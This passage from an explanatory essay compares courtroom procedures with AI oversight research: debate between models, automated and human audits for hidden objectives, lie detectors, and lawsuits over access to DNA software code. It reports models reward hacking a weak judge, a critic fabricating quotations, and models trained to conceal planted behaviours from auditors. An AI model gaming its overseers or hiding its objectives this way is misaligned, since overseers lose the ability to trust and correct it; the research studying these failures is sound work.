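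The midpoint of the extremes does so well because the uniform distribution has hard edges. Ten draws will usually include one near each edge, and the centre is halfway between the edges. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has no edges, and its most extreme draws can land far from the centre by chance. With a variance of 1 for each draw, the average of ten has a variance of 0.1, while the midpoint of the extremes has a variance of about 0.186. The average is now the better estimate, which fits Kobayashi and Froeb's conclusion that neither regime dominates the other. If a safety test occasionally gives a freak result, each side will look for one, and a neutral average is safer.

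### When neither side proves anything

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two interested parties. Even though the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof to learn as much as possible from a contest that looks inconclusive.

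A simpler example than Shin's model shows how this can work. Suppose half of all new AI models are safe. If a model is safe, its developer can prove it with probability 0.8. If it is unsafe, the hospitals can prove that with probability 0.2. Neither side will present proof that hurts it. Suppose a neutral investigator's chance of finding proof is the average of theirs, 0.5. The investigator then learns the truth half the time and guesses otherwise, and so decides wrongly in 25 percent of cases.

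If a judge hears both parties and refuses release whenever nobody proves anything, the judge errs only when a safe model's developer has no proof, which happens in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, of cases. If the judge instead allowed release by default, the judge would err in 40 percent of cases, each time by releasing an unsafe model. A judge who tossed a coin when nobody offered proof would err in 25 percent of cases, the same as the investigator, so the whole advantage comes from ruling against the better-informed party when nobody offers proof.

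In a 1996 draft with the same title, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before. In the example, raising the developer's chance of having proof to 0.9 and lowering the hospitals' to 0.1 leaves the average unchanged but cuts the errors to 5 percent, because the developer's silence becomes stronger evidence. If both parties had a 0.5 chance of having proof, hearing them would be no better than sending the investigator.

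The hospitals never change the result when the default is refusal, because the judge would have refused the unsafe models anyway. When the default is release, their evidence reduces the errors from 50 to 40 percent, so having an opponent partly makes up for placing the burden on the wrong side.

Other things being equal, Hay and Spier's formula puts the burden on the side that can produce the evidence more cheaply, which will often, but not always, be the better-informed side. For example, a company might have a cheap safety test that seldom settles the question, while an outside laboratory has an expensive one that nearly always does. Hay and Spier's formula would then assign the burden based on cost, while Shin's argument would assign it based on who is more likely to have an answer.

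In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek tested which procedure brings out a hidden fact. Participants played the two parties to a dispute over money and the referee who decided it. In the adversarial version, the parties were in charge of developing and presenting the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the end. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation and the parties were only witnesses. The party who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", knew a fact that would discredit his case.

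When only Mr. Wrong knew anything about that fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better when the experimenters gave "Mr. Right" a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding. An opponent therefore seems to need some clue about what is hidden, as well as a motive to look for it. Hospitals that have never heard of attacks spread over several conversations would lack such a clue unless an employee of the developer told them roughly what the fortieth test had tried.

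Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at cases where the decisive fact never came out. Their decision-makers did not reason about this failure the way Shin's argument requires. Those in the adversarial version were also more likely to divide the money equally, which feels fair but rewards a party who has hidden the reason they should get nothing. In a version of the analysis published in 2004, the inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden.

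### Parties who exaggerate and lawyers who expose them

In the models so far, parties could leave evidence out but could not falsify it. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) lets them falsify it at a cost. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the true amount of damages, while the judge knows only what to expect on average. Testifying costs a fixed sum, plus an amount that rises with the square of the gap between the testimony and the truth. Expert witnesses, for instance, may charge more the further they depart from the truth.

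If the parties decide whether to testify, at most one of them will. The plaintiff testifies when the true damages are well above the average, and the defendant when they are well below it. If the difference from the average is smaller than the fixed cost of testifying, both stay silent. Whoever testifies exaggerates, but a judge who understands the incentives can subtract the exaggeration to find the true amount.

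An inquisitorial judge can instead order one party or both to testify. Suppose the true damages are $120,000, and it costs a party $5,000 to exaggerate by $10,000. If the judge hears only the plaintiff, the plaintiff will claim $130,000. If the judge hears both, each claim carries half the weight, so each party exaggerates half as much. The plaintiff claims $125,000 and the defendant claims $115,000. Their exaggerations cost $2,500 in total, half as much as the plaintiff's alone, so hearing both parties is cheaper if the fixed cost of each testimony is below $2,500.

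The model can be extended slightly to cover a judge who takes testimony at face value. The parties in the example would make the same claims as before. This judge would award $10,000 too much after hearing only the plaintiff, but would get the damages exactly right by hearing both parties and splitting the difference. Splitting the difference gives the wrong award if exaggeration costs one side less than the other. If it cost the defendant half as much as the plaintiff, the defendant would claim $110,000 and the award would fall to $117,500.

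Emons and Fluet find that neither procedure is always better. When exaggeration is not too wasteful, the inquisitorial judge does better if accuracy matters a great deal, because that judge can order testimony in cases where both parties would have stayed silent. If the stakes are only moderate, it is better to let the parties decide when a point is worth arguing. When exaggeration is very wasteful and the fixed cost is low, the inquisitorial judge can do better whatever the stakes, by ordering both parties to testify.

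Common-law courts also use cross-examination against omissions, with one side's lawyer questioning the other side's witness. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) studies parties who cannot forge evidence but can withhold it. The cross-examiner wants the court to believe the witness is hiding something, whether or not this is true, and picks questions that sometimes make an honest witness look evasive.

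In their example, a plaintiff must prove the case and the defendant has no access to the evidence. For a given set of evidence, cross-examination alone does not reduce the court's chance of error. It exposes some dishonest plaintiffs but also discredits some honest ones, so some errors shift from favouring the plaintiff to favouring the defendant. The plaintiff also has less reason to gather evidence, since even an honest case may now fail, so decisions get worse overall.

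The court's decisions improve if the plaintiff's own lawyer or the judge may then ask further questions to repair the damage from the first round. With both rounds of questioning, the court makes fewer errors from the same evidence than it would with no questioning at all. The plaintiff may still search less for evidence, however, so the overall gain is uncertain. An AI regulator who invites critics to allege missing tests would likewise need to let the developer answer, because a critic who gains from a refusal will sometimes falsely allege that a test is missing.

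### When the opponent is poor or shut out

The case for the party-run court assumes that the opponent can afford to take part. Kobayashi and Froeb's comparison shows the effect of money. Suppose each investigation gives a random result between 0 and 1, higher results favour the developer, lower results favour the hospitals, and the correct estimate is 0.5. If each side can afford five investigations, their best results average 5/6 and 1/6, and the midpoint between them averages 0.5. If the developer can afford nine and the hospitals one, the developer's best result averages 0.9 and the hospitals' averages 0.5. The midpoint then averages 0.7, although neither side has lied. A judge who knew how many investigations each side had made could correct for this, which is a good reason to make parties report the number.

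Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but they conclude that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because it lets the state control all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, each person's wealth is the main limit on what they can investigate, which can produce large inequalities. Discovery may widen the gap, since a party that cannot pay anyone to read thousands of documents gains little from the right to see them.

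Having money does not guarantee access either. Thomas (2023), in *Which is better*, quotes the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein complaining that parties to adversarial litigation routinely omit material facts from their pleadings or withhold them under privilege, the right to keep certain communications confidential. A developer whose lawyers had commissioned the fortieth test might try to claim privilege over the result. If the claim succeeded, the hospitals would still not have the log, even though they had a motive to seek it, the money to do so and a good idea of what to ask for.

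### When the judge is not paying attention

Even if both sides have all the evidence, they will disagree about what it means, and the judge may be bad at telling which of them is right. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this problem. Each party proposes an interpretation of the same evidence, and the court chooses the interpretation under which that evidence seems more likely. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does.

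If the court can always recognise the more likely interpretation, both parties have to propose the most likely one, because a slightly more modest proposal would beat any exaggeration. Once the court makes mistakes, both parties exaggerate. Froeb and colleagues work through an example, scaled up here, in which damages can be anything up to $1 million and two pieces of evidence point to $200,000 and $500,000. The most likely figure is $349,000, but the defendant argues for $253,000 and the plaintiff for $507,000. The plaintiff wins only 43 percent of the time, but the average award is $362,000, above the most likely figure.

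The bias favours the party with the weaker evidence, because that party has more room to exaggerate. The plaintiff in the example also argues that the evidence is not very informative, which makes an extreme claim easier to reconcile with it. Froeb and colleagues compare this to litigants and political campaigners who try to confuse the issue when the facts are against them.

The average bias here is only $13,000, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates or the court gets better at judging. If the court pays no attention and effectively tosses a coin, both parties make the most extreme claims possible. The plaintiff then gets either nothing or the full $1 million, and the average award is $500,000. Opposing parties can find the evidence for a judge, but somebody still has to recognize which side has the better argument.

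An inattentive judge does a different kind of damage in an inquisitorial court, because the judge's curiosity determines much of what anyone looks for. Lind and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that neutral investigators stop searching once they feel confident about the case. Many investigators would feel that confident after thirty-nine passed tests.

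## Experiments in which AI models are debated or investigated

Courts assume that an attentive judge can follow the evidence, but even an attentive person supervising an AI model may be unable to, because they have less expertise in the subject than the model. Researchers have tried two ways to address this problem. In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. In an *audit*, people or AI agents question the model or examine its internal workings to find undisclosed faults. Debaters must present the evidence themselves, as the parties do in a common-law court, whereas auditors must find it.

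### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models through debate. Two agents see the same question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent provided the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting.

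In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to assess that reply, instead of comparing every destination in the world.

The same method works on a problem too large for the judge to solve. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion. She must also state how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after about forty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

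Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. If the same judge could only check one model's answer, it would be limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. But the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong.

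Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs competed to convince a classifier that could see only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change their colour. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie.

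### Judges who cannot read the story

Later experiments replaced the image with a long story. The debaters could read all of it, but the judge had to answer a question about it from the quotations they chose to reveal, much like a regulator who sees only the test results a developer submits. The quotations had to be genuine, as the pixels did. A debater could still quote selectively, but the opponent, unlike the hospitals, had both a motive to point out what was missing and the full story to quote it from.

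Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.

Early results were uneven. Experiments in 2022 with debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the story. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton used tasks that included mathematics and coding, and let judges see all the material. The team found much weaker effects, and judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

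Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue plausibly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of debate's early success came from bringing evidence to a judge who lacked it, not from helping the judge evaluate it. They also point out that many experiments made consultancy look worse than it is. The experimenters often assigned the consultant an answer, so it had to defend claims it would not have made on its own, whereas real companies that submit misleading files choose to do so.

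### What has changed since 2024

In newer experiments, researchers have tested debate on people's existing beliefs, looked for when it helps, and used it to train models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, that most of them knew little about. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges answered before and after the debate, so the accuracy of their first answers shows how they did without an adviser. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges.

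| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

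People improved after watching a debate but not after hearing one adviser. The result is encouraging but modest. Individual judges still did only 7.6 percentage points better than chance, and they had started below it, so part of the gain may be a return to chance. Among all the people who watched a debate, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61.3 percent answered correctly, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and check the others further, but nearly three-quarters of the verdicts would need those checks.

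Voting helped more than group discussion, which left people's accuracy at about 62 percent. Discussion caused a worse problem in panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone held the wrong one. A panel of identical models adds little protection if discussion leads its members to abandon correct answers.

The mixed results for AI judges fit a condition that Elasky and colleagues identified. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The judge sees both the problem and the solution, so nothing is hidden. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, where the score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.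 In the other two pairings, it made no difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points when a critic took part. These judges seem to have relied on the critic instead of checking for themselves. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a regulator who receives an opponent's report could make the same mistake.

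Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. The rate of false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique may therefore be nearly as good as a full debate when resources for checking a developer's claims are limited.

### Training models to win debates

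Irving and colleagues meant debate as a training method, but most of the early experiments involved no training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate on the hidden-story task and found that judges became more accurate. But more accurate judgments about a story do not show that training by debate makes a model answer more truthfully.

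*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with competition-style mathematics. A model called Alice proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. In one version the judge heard only from Alice, while in the other a critic called Bob, trained from the same model, argued that Alice was wrong. Training used only the judge's verdict to measure correctness, but the researchers had an answer key and could see when the verdicts were wrong.

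With no critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She was learning to convince the judge instead of solving the problems, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody had changed the judge, so the difference must have come from what Alice wrote. An interested party can apparently learn to write submissions that make an overseer less careful.

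With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on the answer key. Her peak was only slightly higher with a critic, but her accuracy stayed near it instead of declining. This stability matters more in practice, because without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

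In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped him from explaining subtle errors fully. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's work, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, but brought no advantage with the normal judge. Fluet and Lanzi's argument for a second round of questioning may therefore matter most when the judge does little checking.

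It was also hard to teach Bob to persuade the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He improved slowly at this, though he learned to recognise wrong answers well when that was his only task. The researchers suggest he improved slowly because the judge was too stubborn or too erratic.

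### False arguments that nobody can pin down

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always find the half of the range where Alice was lying. In 2020, Beth Barnes described what happens when he can't, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with another example about primes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the claim is false. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

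Bob can only guess which claim is false. If Alice splits each claim into ten and hides one falsehood among them, he has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it. If she does this six times in a row, he picks the false claim every time in only one debate in a million. In the other debates, the judge correctly finds that the final claim is true, and Alice wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim into smaller ones. She gains if Bob's probabilities for these smaller claims contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted.

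Suppose again that one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each claim is 90 percent likely to be true but that they cannot all be true, so the argument as a whole fails. To gain by challenging him, Alice would have to show that one of his probabilities is badly wrong, but she knows no more than he does. If she picks a claim at random, it is probably true, and his estimate is off by only 10 points. An argument therefore no longer wins just because nobody can locate its flaw.

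A person judges only the last claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how little the judge may have to check with an ordinary recursive debate about a large software change. The debaters narrow their dispute from the whole change to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

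The drawback is that Bob can now defeat some true arguments by doubting many small steps. To rule this out, the proof assumes that honest arguments are *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if a proof has ten necessary steps, and each is wrong 5 percent of the time but never two at once, the proof fails half the time, so ρ is 10. Now suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4, and a 5 percent chance of error in each study can change the conclusion at most 20 percent of the time.

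The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly. On nearly all questions where both assumptions hold, and whatever Bob does, she can then expect a reward of at least

1/ρ^(*d* + 1),

where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. Against a suitable Bob, an Alice who answers correctly with probability *P* can expect on average no more than

*P*/ρ^(*d* + 1) + η,

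where η is an error that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. This upper limit holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. The protocol may therefore reject a true answer that nobody can support with a stable argument, but it should not make lying pay. The version of the proof published in 2025 defined stability wrongly, and three mathematicians who then joined the paper found and fixed the error in 2026.

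The guarantee is practical only if Alice breaks her argument into a few smaller claims at a time, because Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each level. The factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also applies to average rewards, not to every verdict, and assumes that training finds the strategies the theory describes.

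In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models this way, without success. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, Alice hardly changed her behaviour, and her smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from them. Their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak, since they had only 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could barely play the game. Guan and Hou also did not test obfuscated arguments, so it remains unclear whether capable models would learn to play as the theory predicts.

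### Searching a model for a hidden objective

A debate depends on one of the debaters raising the right point, but in an audit the overseer can look for something that no model has mentioned. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging teams to discover it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the experiment as a blind auditing game, used to analyse eight auditing techniques.

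A team with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only send the model prompts and read its replies did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this game as evidence that access matters. The game doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed, or whether the unsuccessful team could have succeeded with more time or more prompts.

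Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to measure such trade-offs, in which the auditor trains a small neural network as a detector. They varied the detector's size, how many of the audited model's responses it had, and how much of the model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the detector saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added a measure of the model's confidence, then the hidden layers between input and output, one at a time, working backwards from the output.

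| Audit task | Models audited | Most access given | Responses available | Detector size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure unequal treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | All 3 hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer's false responses | 1,500 small classifiers | All 3 hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a language model's lies | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Hidden layers at 6 depths | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

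Access mattered least for measuring unequal treatment, defined as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With moderately large detectors, more responses cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can compare the averages. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internal workings could still allow a good audit of this kind if it answered enough queries.

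In the second task, when the auditor asked for the model's response to one input, the developer sometimes sent the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer while looking plausible. Whether the auditor could detect this deception depended on its level of access. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by how often they would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that saw only the model's answers scored about 0.5, regardless of how many responses the auditor had or how large the detector was.

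Letting the auditor see the model's confidence raised the average score by 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and retains the most information about which input the model actually received. More responses per model also helped, up to about 100, but only when the auditor could see more than the answers.

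The cheating developer in this experiment handed over real internal data, but from the wrong input. A more determined developer could also try to forge the data. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than reversing an answer, but they did not test it. Access through the developer is therefore weaker than access the auditor controls.

In detecting language models' lies, auditors benefited most from access to the first hidden layer, counting back from the output. On average, it raised the score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. An auditor negotiating for access might reasonably give up the deeper layers to get that one, except with Mistral's model, where deeper layers kept improving detection.

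The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. The researchers had trained them on cases in which instructions told the model to deceive. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. When models under similar pressure picked a false answer instead, two of the detectors scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. Training on more transcripts of the familiar lies often made the detectors worse on the unfamiliar ones.

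A real auditor would find all three tasks harder. Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on examples whose right answers they already knew, and some of their reported scores come from the best of 64 attempts. An auditor of a new model usually has no such examples and can't know which attempt was the best.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can now do some of the searching. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and trained them not to disclose those behaviours. They had an AI investigator look for the behaviours with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being tested. An auditor can do that without access to the model's internals, so the hidden-objective game does not show that a search without such access must fail.

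The investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made audits harder. An agent that does well on one kind of planted fault may therefore do badly on a fault that arose in some other way.

What the agent knows at the start also matters. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that what an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context the auditor is given. Block and colleagues found something similar with people in their mock trials, where the opponent did better after receiving a clue about what the other side was hiding. A developer who writes the auditor's briefing may therefore control whether the auditor gets such a clue.

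### What the judge still has to do

A debate needs a judge who can decide one narrow point and will check it. A judge who decides at random gives neither side a reason to be honest, like the inattentive court in Froeb and colleagues' model. A judge with a predictable weakness, such as a preference for long answers, is worse because the debaters learn to exploit it.

An audit demands less of the people who read the results, since a transcript of a model misbehaving is easy to understand, but more of the people who plan the search. If an auditor stops before finding a problem, the report looks the same as one on a model that has no problems.

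The fortieth test would be difficult for both methods. A model debating its own safety may lack information about how its safeguards respond to a request spread over several conversations, and so may an opponent trained from the same model. An auditing agent could discover the failure by testing. The safeguards fail 31 times in 100, so if attempts are independent, ten tries at the right kind of attack would reveal the failure about 98 percent of the time. But an agent that tried thousands of requests, each within a single conversation, might never find it.

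Before relying on an auditing agent, an overseer could measure how much it misses by having someone hide several weaknesses in a test copy of the model and counting how many the agent finds. These could include one that shows up only across several conversations. The agent must not know what the weaknesses are, and neither should the developer who writes its briefing.

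## Lawsuits in which one side controls the AI evidence

In the auditing experiments, researchers decided how much of the model each auditor could see. Someone who sues over an AI system has to get that access from an unwilling opponent. American courts can compel disclosure through discovery, but the party asking must show that the evidence is relevant and worth the cost of producing it.

Cen and colleagues argue that a claimant in these lawsuits faces a catch-22. The claimant needs facts about the system to justify a request for access, but the company needn't reveal those facts until the request has been justified. They call this the *privatization of proof*, in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand reasons for access while withholding the facts needed to give them.

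The hospitals in the AI example would soon run into this problem. If they asked for the log of an attack spread over several conversations, the developer could reply that they had no reason to think it existed. If they asked for every safety log instead, the developer could call the request a fishing expedition. It could also object that its logs are trade secrets, however much the hospitals need them.

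### Two courts and one DNA program

TrueAllele is a program that analyses samples containing DNA from several people. It calculates a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the laboratory data are if the suspect contributed DNA to the sample than if an unrelated person did. Cybergenetics, the company that sells TrueAllele, keeps its source code of about 170,000 lines secret.

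Martell Chubbs faced trial in California for a 1977 murder. One laboratory found that his DNA matched a crime-scene profile that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would share. Cybergenetics then reported a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer said that DNA was the only evidence against him, and asked for the source code of Cybergenetics's software to challenge the larger figure.

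The trial judge ordered disclosure and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused. In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order and required the defence to make a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary. A defence expert had said that nobody could fully check the analysis without the code, but had not explained how he would use it. The court also took the defence lawyer's understanding of TrueAllele's published method as a sign that she could manage without the code. Cen and colleagues object that many different programs can implement the same method, so a description of the method can't reveal a mistake in the company's program.

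Six years later, the defence won in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert read the code under supervision, taking notes only by hand, with an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, had estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish. The court ordered the prosecution to provide the code under a protective order, which limits how recipients may use the material. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that reviewers of TrueAllele had won an electronic copy they could run and test.

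The New Jersey court also required a particularized need, but spelled out how a judge should assess it. The judge should consider how specific the request is and whether it has a rational basis, including support from experts. The judge should also consider how the court could protect the company's secrets, and any other relevant facts. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, could explain what a review might find because he had already examined the code of two similar programs.

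One of these was the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, which New York City's medical examiner developed. ProPublica reported that the office had used it in about 1,350 criminal cases since 2011 and had successfully opposed defence requests for the code. In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order its disclosure. Reviewers discovered that FST sometimes dropped DNA locations from its calculation without telling the user, which made it overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Neither the publications about FST nor its validation materials indicated that it was supposed to do this. Caproni later unsealed the code so that anyone could inspect it, as ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes.

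Pickett's lawyers therefore got around the catch-22 with facts from another case. Since they couldn't point to an error in TrueAllele, they showed that a similar program had passed its validation studies despite a serious error.

The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, seven of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin, the program's developer, was an author of six of those seven, and the other acknowledged his professional guidance. The New Jersey court found that none of the 36 studies had checked whether the code correctly carried out the method. It also noted that the first appeal court to accept TrueAllele, in Pennsylvania in 2012, had cited two studies without mentioning Perlin's part in both. Later courts cited that decision although no opponent had examined the code, and the New Jersey judges called the resulting line of precedents a "house of cards".

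The New Jersey decision has weaknesses too. The court conceded that testing had first revealed the errors in STRmix, the other program Adams had reviewed, and that forensic guidelines call for testing instead of code review. STRmix (2021) complained that briefs to the court contained some incorrect information about its program. Prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider because the opinion "relied on incorrect information", according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021).

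Testing can show how often a program implicates the wrong person, but it can't establish the correct likelihood ratio for a particular sample, because there is no true value to compare it with. Slides from Cybergenetics (2022) list the results of nine methods on the Chubbs data, ranging from about ten thousand to 1.6 quintillion. All nine implicated Chubbs, and the four highest were within a factor of 70 of one another. This supports the company's conclusion that the DNA was Chubbs's, but not the precision of its figure. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016.

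Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's source code. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them.

| Legal test for scientific evidence | Disclosure refused | Disclosure ordered |
|---|---|---|
| *Frye* (general acceptance), state courts | 12 | 1 |
| Georgia's test, similar to *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's hybrid test | 2 | 1 |
| *Daubert* (several reliability factors), state courts | 3 | 0 |
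| *Daubert*, federal courts | 0 | 1 |

The state courts that applied *Daubert* refused disclosure, even though judges using that standard consider whether a method can be tested, which might seem to favour disclosure. Most of the groups are too small to compare, and the 24 decisions are not independent, since judges relied on one another's rulings. The three successful requests are more informative. All of them came late in the series, and each used specific evidence of errors that reviewers had found in comparable software. When a court orders disclosure, it also supplies facts that the next defendant may need, which a refusal would withhold.

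### Training data and deleted conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It alleged that they had trained AI models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced those articles. The Times and other publishers wanted to search the training data and the logs of ChatGPT's responses to users. Cen and colleagues describe disputes over both.

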